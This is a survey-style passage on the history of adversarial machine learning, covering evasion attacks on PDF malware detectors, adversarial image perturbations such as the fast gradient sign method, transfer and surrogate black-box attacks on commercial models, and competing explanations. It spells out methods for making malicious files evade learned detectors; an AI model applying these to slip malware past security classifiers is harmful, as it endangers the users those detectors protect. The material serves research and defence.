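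The PDF format also limits the changes an attacker can make. Software can edit a PDF by leaving the old contents in place and appending new objects with a new cross-reference table, so adding harmless material is easy. Removing an object is riskier because it can corrupt the file or disable the attack. The attacker must therefore keep x ≥ x⁰ for every keyword, where x⁰ is the original list of keyword counts and x is the altered one. In an image, by contrast, the attacker can make a pixel either darker or lighter.

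Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, built a detector that classified PDF files by how their objects are nested. It missed 44 of 38,207 malicious files and wrongly flagged 10 of 90,834 harmless ones. The detector was an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a nonlinear classifier that scores a file by its similarity to the training examples. To test it against evasion, they took the file it scored as most clearly harmless and copied all of that file's features into 5,000 malicious files. The detector had missed 28 of these before the change and missed 30 after it. The same attack cut the accuracy of a linear SVM to about 50%.

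They had no mathematical explanation for this robustness, but guessed that the classifier's nonlinear transformation is hard to invert, so an attacker can't tell which changes to the file would produce the desired change in the score. Barreno and colleagues had raised the same possibility. But an attacker who copies features from a harmless file takes no account of how an RBF classifier works.

### Following the gradient

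Biggio and Roli recall reading that paper and wondering what would happen if the attack were designed for a nonlinear classifier. The gradient at the current file shows which small change would lower the score fastest. The attacker can make that change and compute the gradient again, without having to invert the transformation. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), by Biggio, Corona and colleagues including Šrndić and Laskov, turned this into a general attack.

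Let g(x) be the discriminant function, the score that the classifier compares with a threshold. A file counts as malicious if g(x) is positive. Starting from a malicious file x⁰, the attacker tries to

- minimise g(x)
- subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Getting g(x) just below zero would be enough to evade the classifier today, but its designer could catch such a file by moving the threshold slightly. The attack therefore uses the whole budget to make the score as low as it can. It works by gradient descent:

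1. Compute the gradient of g at the current x.
2. Take a small step in the direction that lowers g fastest.
3. If x has gone over the budget or broken another constraint, move it back to the edge of what is allowed.
4. Repeat until the score stops falling.

Keyword counts are whole numbers, so for PDFs each step changes the count that best matches the gradient. With a linear classifier the gradient is the same everywhere, and the attack amounts to adding good words. With an RBF kernel, the score is

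g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

Here the xᵢ are training examples, yᵢ is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for a harmless one, and αᵢ is the example's weight, set during training. The constant γ determines how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. Gradient descent on this function moves the file towards nearby harmless examples and away from malicious ones.

This fading can stall the attack. With γ = 1, the influence of a training example is multiplied by 0.37 at a distance of 1 and by about 0.0001 at a distance of 3. A file that has moved far from all the training examples has almost no gradient to follow and may get stuck while the classifier still labels it malicious. Neural networks have flat regions too. The ones in this study passed their final score through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and has slope g(1 − g), where g is its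 output. When the output is 0.9999, the slope is about 0.0001. Training also hardly constrains a classifier's score far from the training examples, so an attacker's surrogate model may score files there differently from the target.

Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that estimates how densely harmless examples are packed around x. The attacker now minimises

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h)

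where the sum runs over n harmless examples, h determines how far the influence of each one reaches, and λ determines how much the whole term counts. Even where g is flat, this term draws the file towards real harmless files, in a region where a surrogate is more trustworthy. The researchers call it mimicry. It makes the route less direct, so the attacker may need more changes to reach the same score.

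### The digit and PDF tests

The first demonstration attacked a linear SVM trained to tell 3s from 7s on 100 images from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The attack could change an image by at most 5,000 grey levels in total, about what it takes to turn 20 pixels from black to white. Without mimicry, the classifier soon took a 3 for a 7, although the image only faintly resembled a 7. With mimicry (λ = 10), the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits. It is debatable whether that image counts as an adversarial example, since a person might also hesitate over it.

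For the PDF tests, Biggio and colleagues collected 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, trained on half of them and attacked the malicious files in the other half. They averaged the results over five such splits. The classifiers counted occurrences of about 100 keywords, and each classifier's threshold was set to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords. A limit on additions makes sense even though nobody reads them. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) points out that larger files take longer to send and so infect fewer computers.

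Five to ten added keywords were almost always enough to evade the linear SVM. The attack usually repeated /Linearized, a keyword found mainly in legitimate files, until its count reached the maximum of 100 or the attack reached its limit on changes. The RBF SVM was harder to evade but showed a similar pattern. The attack was much less successful against neural networks because, for most malicious files, the gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped after a few steps. Adding mimicry (λ = 500) let it evade the networks far more often and also made it much more successful against one of the RBF classifiers. Mimicry hindered the attack on linear SVMs, which already worked without it.

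In these tests, the attacker knew the classifier completely. In another set, the attacker knew only the features and the type of classifier, and trained a surrogate on 100 other files, a fifth as many as the target was trained on. The attacker labelled these files by submitting them to the target, but their true labels worked about as well. Without mimicry, the success rate was only slightly lower than with full knowledge, so keeping the trained parameters secret gave little protection.

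The algorithm altered lists of keyword counts rather than actual files, but Biggio and colleagues considered it straightforward to change a file to match. Šrndić and Laskov (2014) used actual files in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*. They attacked PDFrate, a public online service that scored PDFs with a random forest, a collection of 1,000 decision trees that vote on the answer. Decision trees have no useful gradient, so one of their methods was to attack a surrogate model that had one. They inserted dummy content that PDF readers ignore, which let them control about a third of the features. For 100 malicious files, scores fell from almost 100% to a median of about 33% when they knew only the features, and to about 28% when they also knew the type of classifier and had its training data. This undermined their earlier suggestion that nonlinearity makes a detector hard to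 evade.

Some attacks did not use gradients. In *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb*, Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto (2013) tried the reverse of mimicry, hiding malicious content inside a harmless PDF so that most of the file's structure remained harmless. Several detectors missed these files.

### Imperceptible changes to photographs

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a deep network classify it differently. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to see what deep networks had learned and were not studying security. They expected to find visible changes to the background or to the shape of the object, but the changes they found were almost invisible. They called the altered images "adversarial examples".

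For an image x with m numbers and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the perturbation r that would

- minimise ‖r‖₂
- subject to f(x + r) = l
- and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The last condition, the box constraint, keeps every pixel between black and white. Biggio and colleagues had fixed the budget and lowered the score as far as possible, whereas here the wrong answer is fixed and the change is as small as possible. Solving this exactly is too hard for a large network, so Szegedy and colleagues used a substitute:

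minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l), subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The loss is low when the network assigns a high probability to l, and c sets how heavily changes to the image are penalized. If c is too high, the image hardly changes and the network still classifies it correctly, while if c is too low, the network misclassifies the image but the change is larger than necessary. The researchers searched for a value in between, solving the problem for each c with L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that uses recent gradients to estimate how the slopes are changing. This method may not find the smallest perturbation that causes an error.

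"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) measured distortion as the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation divided by √n, where n is the number of pixel values. This gives a typical change per value on a scale from 0 to 1. On AlexNet, a leading classifier of ImageNet photographs, the average over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two of the usual 256 brightness levels. AlexNet classified every altered photograph shown in the paper as "ostrich". The researchers also fooled a car recogniser built on a network with about a billion parameters, trained on some 10 million YouTube images. In every network they studied, for every image they tried, they found an adversarial example with a hard-to-see change.

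### Examples that fool other networks

Szegedy and colleagues then showed adversarial examples made for one model to other models. For this they used MNIST and small models, including a linear classifier with a 7.4% error rate on test images. Two networks had two hidden layers each, with either 100 or 200 units per layer. Another started as an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. These three networks got between 1.5% and 1.9% of test images wrong. The table gives the share of altered training images that each model misclassified:

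| Images altered to fool | Linear classifier | 100-unit network | 200-unit network | Autoencoder network | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 100% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 0.062 |
| 100-unit network | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% | 0.058 |
| 200-unit network | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder network | 23.4% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% | 0.086 |
| No model (random noise) | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 0.1 |
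| No model (random noise) | 15.6% | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% | 0.3 |

Szegedy and colleagues describe the share of examples that transfer as relatively large, which overstates the result for some of these pairs. Still, random noise of 0.1 did not fool the 100-unit or 200-unit network on any image, while smaller perturbations designed for a different model fooled them up to a fifth of the time. In another comparison, the classifier still got 51% of the digits right after noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hardly readable, but adversarial perturbations of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

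All these models were trained on the same images, so they may have picked up the same quirks. To check, the researchers divided the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B on one half and network C on the other. A and C had the same design, while B had layers of different sizes. Each network misclassified about 2% of ordinary test images. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the error rate on test images with the smallest perturbation that worked, around 0.06. The second is the error rate after the researchers enlarged that perturbation to 0.1.

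| Images altered to fool | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 100% / 100% | 26.2% / 98% | 5.9% / 43% |
| Network B | 6.25% / 96% | 100% / 100% | 5.1% / 22% |
| Network C | 8.2% / 27% | 8.2% / 50% | 100% / 100% |
| No network (random noise) | 2.2% / 2.6% | 2.6% / 2.8% | 2.4% / 2.7% |

When the perturbations are as small as possible, few examples transfer between networks that share no training data. A minimal perturbation moves the image just across one network's boundary, and another network's boundary is presumably in a slightly different place. When the perturbations are enlarged, between 22% and 50% of the images fool a network trained on the other half of the data, while noise of the same size has almost no effect. This is good evidence that separately trained networks share weaknesses. It also gives attackers who can't see the target's parameters a reason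 to aim for a confident error, as Biggio and colleagues did.

### Why accurate networks were expected to be safe

Researchers trusted these networks mainly because of their test accuracy. A network that correctly classifies 98% of digits it has never seen has evidently learned something general about digits, so it seemed that it would also correctly classify a familiar digit with changes too small to see. Szegedy and colleagues note that researchers took this for granted, and that researchers thought it more impressive for a network to recognise the same object from a new viewpoint, where almost every pixel is different.

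A test set, however, only measures how often a network makes errors on images like those in the set. If adversarial images almost never occur there by chance, a network can score very well and still misclassify an image nearly identical to each one in the set. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial images are extremely rare but scattered everywhere, though they admitted that they did not understand this well. The transfer results made it less likely that the errors were just an accident of one training run or the result of overfitting one set of images.

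The researchers also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change to its input. For the eight layers with trained weights, the limits ranged from 2.75 to 11. Their product is about 790,000, which allows a tiny change to the input to become a large change in the output. It does not prove that this happens, because the worst cases for different layers need not coincide. Low limits would have guaranteed that no small perturbation could change the output much.

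Szegedy and colleagues also tried adding adversarial examples to the training data. A 100-unit network trained this way misclassified under 1.2% of ordinary test digits, compared with 1.6% for a similar network trained with only a penalty on large weights. The improvement required adversarial examples for the inner layers as well as for the images. The experiment measured accuracy on ordinary digits, so it did not show whether the network was harder to fool.

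### Who was first

Biggio and Roli date the field from 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues attacked linear spam filters, followed soon afterwards by Lowd and Meek. They call it a misconception that the field began with Szegedy and colleagues' 2014 conference paper, as many later papers say. By 2007 there was a workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments, and in 2011 *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Huang, Joseph and colleagues, used its title as the name of an emerging field. Biggio and Roli also complain that researchers working on deep networks rediscovered known methods, including surrogate models and repeated gradient steps that keep the total change to an input within a set limit.

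Biggio and Roli have a good case that the general problem had been studied earlier. Dalvi and colleagues formulated evasion as an optimisation problem nine years before Szegedy and colleagues did, and trained a filter to account for it. The Szegedy paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, cites nothing on spam or malware. Biggio and Roli describe the two gradient attacks of 2013 as a parallel discovery from different starting points, and do not accuse anyone of copying.

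Some of their claims about their own group's work need qualifying. They say that their 2013 paper contained the first adversarial examples on MNIST digits against nonlinear algorithms, but its digit attack was on a linear SVM, and its nonlinear targets were PDF detectors. They also claim the first experiment in which adversarial examples made against a surrogate model transferred to the target, but in 2004 Graham-Cumming had used a second spam filter to find words that would get past the first, though without gradients and on a single inbox.

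In 2013, Biggio and colleagues contributed a method that works on any classifier with a usable gradient, and gave evidence that someone with only a small surrogate dataset can evade a nonlinear malware detector. Szegedy and colleagues showed that the best image classifiers of the time failed on changes people could hardly see, and that some of these changes also fooled networks with other designs and other training data. The work on spam had given little reason to expect this. Although nobody thought that word-counting filters read email as people do, many thought that a network which recognised objects in photographs saw roughly what they saw.

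## The first explanations and the linear argument, 2013 to 2016

By the end of 2013 researchers could reliably produce adversarial examples for image classifiers, but they had no good explanation of why such inputs exist. An explanation has to cover at least these facts:

- Almost every input has an adversarial example nearby.
- The change can be too small for people to notice.
- Random noise of the same size does very little.
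- Many adversarial examples transfer to models with other designs or other training data.
- Linear classifiers have adversarial examples too.

### Rare pockets of error

Szegedy and colleagues thought that adversarial images were very rare but scattered everywhere, and compared them to the rational numbers, which can be written as fractions. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrated the comparison with a classifier that labels numbers as positive or negative and gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random from a continuous range is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier scores perfectly on any random test. But every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, which the classifier gets wrong.

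Such a classifier would account for the first three facts on the list, but it is unclear why training would produce anything so strange. Szegedy and colleagues pointed to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, which presumably leaves room for many small pockets of error. However, a linear classifier also has adversarial examples, even though its single flat boundary leaves no room for pockets. Pockets also make transfer hard to explain, since two separately trained networks would need to have them in the same places.

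Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested whether adversarial images lie in tiny pockets by adding random noise to them. If they do, a little noise should move them out. Tabacof and Valle made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, two trained on MNIST and one on ImageNet, and tested 100 noisy copies of each image at every noise level. Moving all of them out of the wrong regions took considerably stronger noise than the perturbations that had put them there, especially on ImageNet. The regions are therefore fairly large, although the original images were even more stable under noise.

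There may nevertheless be an enormous number of adversarial regions around each image. *Multi-attacks* (2023) found single perturbations that, when added to more than 100 different photographs, made an ImageNet classifier give each one a wrong label chosen in advance. With 1,000 classes, there are 10³⁰⁰ ways to assign labels to 100 photographs. Using a simple calculation based on such counts, the paper estimated that each image is surrounded by something like 10 to the power of several hundred distinct regions, all classified with high confidence.

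### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, which is nearly the opposite of what Szegedy's earlier paper had suggested. Their argument starts with a linear classifier, whose score is the weighted sum w·x = Σ wᵢxᵢ. Adding a perturbation η to the input changes the score by

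w·η = Σ wᵢηᵢ

Suppose the attacker may change each input number by at most ε. The most that any term can add is ε|wᵢ|, which happens when ηᵢ is +ε for a positive weight and −ε for a negative one. The best perturbation is therefore η = ε sign(w), and it moves the score by

ε Σ |wᵢ| = εmn

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation is ε however large n is, while its effect on the score grows in proportion to n.

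If a photograph has 150,528 pixel values, the weights are all 0.01 or −0.01, and ε = 1/255, a single brightness level, then the aligned change moves the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel, so the typical change is only √150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.015. If the score is the log-odds of one class against another, the aligned change takes the classifier from 95% confidence in the right answer to 95% confidence in the wrong one, while the random change lowers its confidence in the right answer only to about 94.9%.

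Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking pictures. A person sees the panda and overlooks the faint pattern on top of it, but a weighted sum responds to any pattern that lines up with its weights. An ordinary digital image does not record differences smaller than one brightness level, so a classifier should ignore them.

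### The fast gradient sign method

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers make these networks behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train. A common unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its graph is two straight lines. When designers use units with an S-shaped curve, they try to keep them in the middle of the curve, where it is nearly straight.

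If the loss J is roughly linear near x, then a small perturbation η changes it by about η·∇ₓJ, where ∇ₓJ is the gradient with respect to the input. This is a weighted sum again, with slopes in place of weights, so the best perturbation within the budget is

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for the model's parameters and y for the correct label. This is the fast gradient sign method. If three pixels have slopes of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.05 and ε is 0.1, the method changes them by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, and the loss should rise by about 0.055. It needs only one gradient calculation, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had to solve a whole series of optimisation problems for each image.

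The best-known result, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, involves a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from Google, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After each pixel value was changed by 0.007, about one brightness level on the scale the network used, it labelled the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The perturbation alone looks like coloured static, and the network labelled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

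Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked whole test sets, including that of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

| Model | Images | ε | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (softmax regression) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
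| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The MNIST changes are easy to see, since 0.25 is a quarter of the distance from black to white. The researchers defend changes this large by arguing that each pixel essentially means ink or no ink, and that people can easily read the altered digits.

They took the success of a method that needs so little computation as evidence for the linear explanation. This evidence is suggestive, but one step along the gradient can also succeed on a function that curves considerably, as long as the loss is higher at the end of the step.

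### Transfer and radial basis functions

According to the linear account, the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches. Any large enough change that points in roughly the same direction as the gradient will fool the model, so adversarial examples fill wide regions. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a 4 steadily along the gradient sign direction and found that the wrong answers were stable over a wide range of perturbation sizes, ε.

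This makes transfer much easier to explain. Suppose a second linear classifier also has weights of size 0.01, but their signs match those of the first classifier for only 60% of the pixel values. The other 40% of the changes now push the wrong way, which leaves a fifth of the original effect, or about 1.2. This is still nearly 80 times the effect of random signs.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that separately trained networks have similar gradients because they all resemble the linear classifier one would get from the same training data, and because this classifier hardly depends on which part of the data it learns from. To test this, they made adversarial examples for a maxout network and gave them to a softmax regression model and an RBF network, which is confident only near certain points in input space. Softmax regression chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network in 84.6%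 of the cases where both were wrong, and the RBF network did so in 54.3%.

The difference supports the proposal by Goodfellow and colleagues, but 54.3% is high for a model that is supposed to be the nonlinear exception, since guessing evenly among the nine wrong digits would give 11%. They conclude that the RBF network also has a strong linear component. Another possibility is that some digits look alike, so any model would tend to misread a damaged 4 as a 9. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis does not explain every error that transfers.

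The researchers also used the RBF network as their example of a model that resists attack. With ε = 0.25 it got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. Its advantage was mostly its low confidence when it was wrong. The researchers could not scale the idea up, because every deeper model nonlinear enough to resist the attack did badly even on its training data. They believed that models that are easy to train are also easy to fool.

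They also tested two other explanations and found evidence against both. The first was that networks err because they learn only to separate classes, not what real images look like. But a model trained to represent the images themselves got 97.5% of adversarial digits wrong. The second was that each network has its own quirks, which would average out over many networks. But an attack on twelve maxout networks combined still produced an error rate of 91.1%.

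### Fooling images

In the same month, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) reported a related failure in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They produced images that people could not recognise but that networks confidently labelled as familiar objects. These "fooling images" are not adversarial examples under the stricter definition, because they are not altered versions of existing images.

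Their main method imitates evolution. A program starts with random images, mutates them, and keeps the highest-scoring image for each class. One version mutates individual pixels, which produces something like television static. The other mutates a small formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which produces regular patterns.

For MNIST, both versions soon produced images that a network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. Static worked less well on AlexNet. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet classes was about 22%, though 45 classes reached 99%. The patterns reached a median of 88% after 5,000 generations. They often contained some feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". Removing some of the repeated elements usually lowered the confidence slightly, which suggests that the network added up evidence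 from local details regardless of how they fitted together.

Many of these images also fooled other networks. When two ImageNet networks differed only in their random starting weights, they gave the same label to about 64% of the images evolved for one of them. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet. Retraining with an extra "fooling image" class did not help on MNIST, even after 15 rounds. On ImageNet it cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network had partly learned to spot the drawing style. It put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of formula into the new class.

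Nguyen and colleagues explain this by arguing that a classifier learns to divide up all of image space, including the vast areas with no training images, so an image deep inside the region for "lion" gets a high score even if it is nothing like a lion. This fits well with the linear account, since a linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the boundary.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that fooling a network did not require evolved images, at least on simpler datasets. They fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a maxout network trained on MNIST, and it assigned 98.35% of them to some digit with a probability above one half. Softmax regression did this for 59.8% of the samples and an RBF network for none. To get a particular class on CIFAR-10, they added one gradient step to the noise, which worked 75.3% of the time on average. They acknowledged that ImageNet might need more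 than this, and the poor results of evolved static on AlexNet suggest that it does.

*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), the slides from a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, presents together the findings that a network's answer may change completely when an input is altered in ways people can't see, and may stay the same after changes they find enormous. A network evidently groups inputs very differently from the way a person does.

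### Is high dimension enough?

Tanay and Griffin objected that the linear argument leaves out the size of the score itself. If n grows and the weights and pixel values stay similar, the change in the score, w·η, grows in proportion to n, but so does the score, w·x. They trained linear SVMs to separate 3s from 7s at 28 by 28 pixels and again after enlarging the images to 200 by 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of test digits took perturbations with ℓ2 norms of 4.6 and 31, which is almost the same change per pixel (0.16 and 0.155), even though the larger images had about fifty times as many dimensions.

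This objection works only if the weights line up well enough with the image. Suppose the 150,528 inputs are all 0.5 or −0.5 and the weights are again of size 0.01. If every weight has the same sign as its input, the score is about 753, and a change of 5.9 is negligible. If the signs are unrelated, the typical score is about 1.9, and a change of 5.9 easily reverses its sign. Enlarging a digit copies the useful signal too, so the score grows in proportion to the perturbation's effect.

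Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier's weights line up exactly with the difference between the classes. The images are 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the left half and to weight the right half evenly. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, and then a person would no longer be sure of the class either. The classifier therefore has no adversarial examples, even though it is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

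Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that for almost any network with random weights, fixed depth and reasonable width, a small step along the gradient reverses the sign of the output. The step's length is about 1/√d of the input's length, where d is the number of inputs, times a constant that grows with depth. With 150,528 inputs, 1/√d is about 0.26%. The proof shows that these networks are very close to linear around the input. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) had proved a similar result for two layers, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers other kinds of unit. So the linear mechanism Goodfellow and colleagues described does occur in deep networks, but these networks are untrained, and Bartlett and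 colleagues leave open whether trained ones are vulnerable for the same reason.

### A boundary tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin proposed another explanation, in which real images take up only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. A boundary can separate the classes correctly where it crosses the sheet, yet tilt so far toward the sheet that it runs close to the images on both sides.

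Suppose each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, where x₁ is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and x₂ is always 0. The sign of either score, x₁ or x₁ + 10x₂, classifies all of these inputs correctly. With the first score, every input is 1 away from the boundary. With the second, the distance is only about 0.1, because an attacker can also change x₂, which never varies in the data. For an input with x₁ = 1, lowering both numbers by 0.1 takes the second score from 1 to −0.1, but the first only to 0.9.

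The second number doesn't have to be exactly constant. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary along the second direction from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classifier's answer for only 0.2% of the data, so its accuracy on a test set would barely change.

They measured the tilt relative to a simple classifier that assigns each image to the class whose average image is closer. If the boundary passes midway between the two averages, tilting it by an angle δ multiplies its distance from each of them by cos δ. A tilt of 80 degrees reduces the distance to about a sixth.

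In their account, overfitting tilts the boundary. They trained SVMs on 3s and 7s with different amounts of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The tilt was about 4 degrees with the strongest penalty and about 83 degrees with a very weak one. Test accuracy was highest with a penalty between the two. They then replaced 5% of the images in the black-and-white problem with pure noise. The boundary still tilted by only 3 degrees in an SVM with a suitable penalty, but it tilted by 87 degrees to fit the noise in an SVM without one. The perturbations that fooled the SVM without a penalty were faint, meaningless speckle, much like those that fool GoogLeNet.

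Tanay and Griffin therefore distinguished adversarial examples caused by tilting that improves accuracy from those caused by tilting that does not. They guessed that the ones in deep networks are of the second kind and that the right regularisation might remove them, but they did not know how to regularise a deep network this way. Some of their own results complicate the guess. When they rescaled each pixel by how much it varied and then trained the SVM with the penalty that gave the best accuracy, it tilted by about 86 degrees and had a test error of only 1.2%. Overfitting also does not readily explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on separate halves of the data.

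They also objected to the linear account because Goodfellow and colleagues needed visible changes to fool linear classifiers, roughly in the shape of an average 3 minus an average 7. That may have more to do with MNIST than with linear models, since the blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* extended the attack to linear classifiers of photographs.

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) also used tilting to interpret adversarial training, conjecturing that training on adversarial examples removes the tilt along directions of low variance.

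### How straight trained networks are

Measurements on trained networks can also test the linear account. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) reports that image networks behave roughly linearly near images in which they recognise an object, but not everywhere. When predicting the change in the score, a linear approximation fitted near such images had an error orders of magnitude smaller than that of an approximation that assumed linearity everywhere.

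*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) was less favourable to the linear argument. A ReLU network consists of many flat pieces joined at edges, and the paper introduced a way to list every piece along a straight line between two inputs. The line from an image to its fast gradient sign version crossed many pieces, often more than a line of the same length in a random direction. If the linear argument were exactly right, both images would lie on the same piece. Slopes along the line differed from the slope at the original image by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attack were closer to linear, with up to five times fewer pieces over the same distance.

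The two measurements may be compatible, since slopes can vary greatly from piece to piece while the total change stays close to a straight line. Even so, Sotoudeh and Thakur's results make it hard to argue that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) also found that linearity alone may not explain the loss of accuracy. The effect of linearity was stronger when combined with the rule that a classifier's probabilities must add up to 1, so that raising the probability of one class lowers those of the others.

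The arithmetic of the linear argument still holds. A weighted sum responds far more to many small coordinated changes than to random ones, and a network's gradient is usually accurate enough to choose those changes. High dimension makes this dangerous only if the classifier gives a lot of weight to patterns that contribute little to its score on real images, as it does when its boundary is tilted. Neither Goodfellow and colleagues nor Tanay and Griffin established why ordinary training would give deep networks such weights.

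## Other kinds of model and physical objects, 2014 to 2026

Most of the early attacks followed a gradient, and the adversarial examples they produced were computer files. From 2015 on, researchers also attacked models that have no gradient, and they tried to fool cameras with printed pictures and solid objects. Nearly every kind of model they tried was vulnerable. Results varied much more when they gave an adversarial example to a model other than its original target, or showed an altered object to a camera from a new angle.

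### Transfer between kinds of model

In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) compared five kinds of classifier on MNIST digits: neural networks, SVMs, logistic regression, decision trees and nearest neighbours. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single pixels. Nearest neighbours has no training phase. It stores the training images and gives a new image the label of the stored images closest to it.

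The researchers first tested transfer within each kind. They split the training images into five sets of 10,000 and trained one model of each kind on each set. Logistic regression models misclassified more than 94% of the examples made for other logistic regression models, and neural networks misclassified at least 49% of those made for other neural networks. The other three kinds were somewhat more resistant. Many more examples transferred than in the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, partly because the changes were large, up to 0.3 per pixel for the neural networks.

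Next they trained one model of each kind on the full training set and exchanged adversarial examples between them. The decision tree was the most vulnerable, misclassifying between 47.20% and 89.29% of the examples, depending on which model the examples were made for. The neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%. Examples made for logistic regression fooled the SVM 91.43% of the time and the tree 87.42% of the time. Letting all five models vote gave only partial protection, since the vote was wrong on 44.14% of the examples made for logistic regression. The comparison is a little uneven because the attack on the decision tree made changes less than a tenth as large in total as the other attacks did, which gave its examples less chance of fooling the other models.

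Papernot and colleagues used transfer to attack models that Amazon and Google had trained for them on MNIST. They could see only the labels these models gave, so they built a surrogate:

1. Take 100 digits and ask the target to label them.
2. Train a surrogate on these labels.
3. Make an altered copy of each image by taking a small step along the surrogate's gradient for the target's label.
4. Ask the target to label the copies, add them to the training set and train the surrogate again.

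Each round doubles the training set, so three rounds take 800 queries. Using logistic regression as the surrogate, the researchers then altered 10,000 digits by up to 0.3 per pixel. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of them and Google's 88.94%. Amazon's model turned out to be a logistic regression too, and examples transfer most easily between models of that kind. The experiment shows that an attacker doesn't need to know what kind of model they are attacking, but changes of this size to a digit are easy to see.

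### Trees without a gradient

A decision tree's answer can change only when a pixel crosses one of the tree's thresholds. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, so attacks that follow the slope don't work. Šrndić and Laskov had avoided this problem by attacking a surrogate model. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) showed how to compute the smallest successful change exactly in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*.

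They studied ensembles, which add up the scores held in the leaves of many trees. The method represents every threshold question by a variable that is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and every leaf by a variable that is 1 if the input ends up there. The answers must be consistent (a pixel below 0.3 is also below 0.5), each tree must end in the one leaf that fits the answers, and the total score must produce the wrong classification. A standard solver looks for the nearest input that meets all of these conditions, much as Dalvi and colleagues' integer program looked for the smallest change that would disguise a spam message. The problem is NP-complete in the worst case, but the solver could handle ordinary ensembles. A failed gradient attack does not rule out an adversarial example, but a report from the solver that no solution exists does, as *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*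 (2019) points out.

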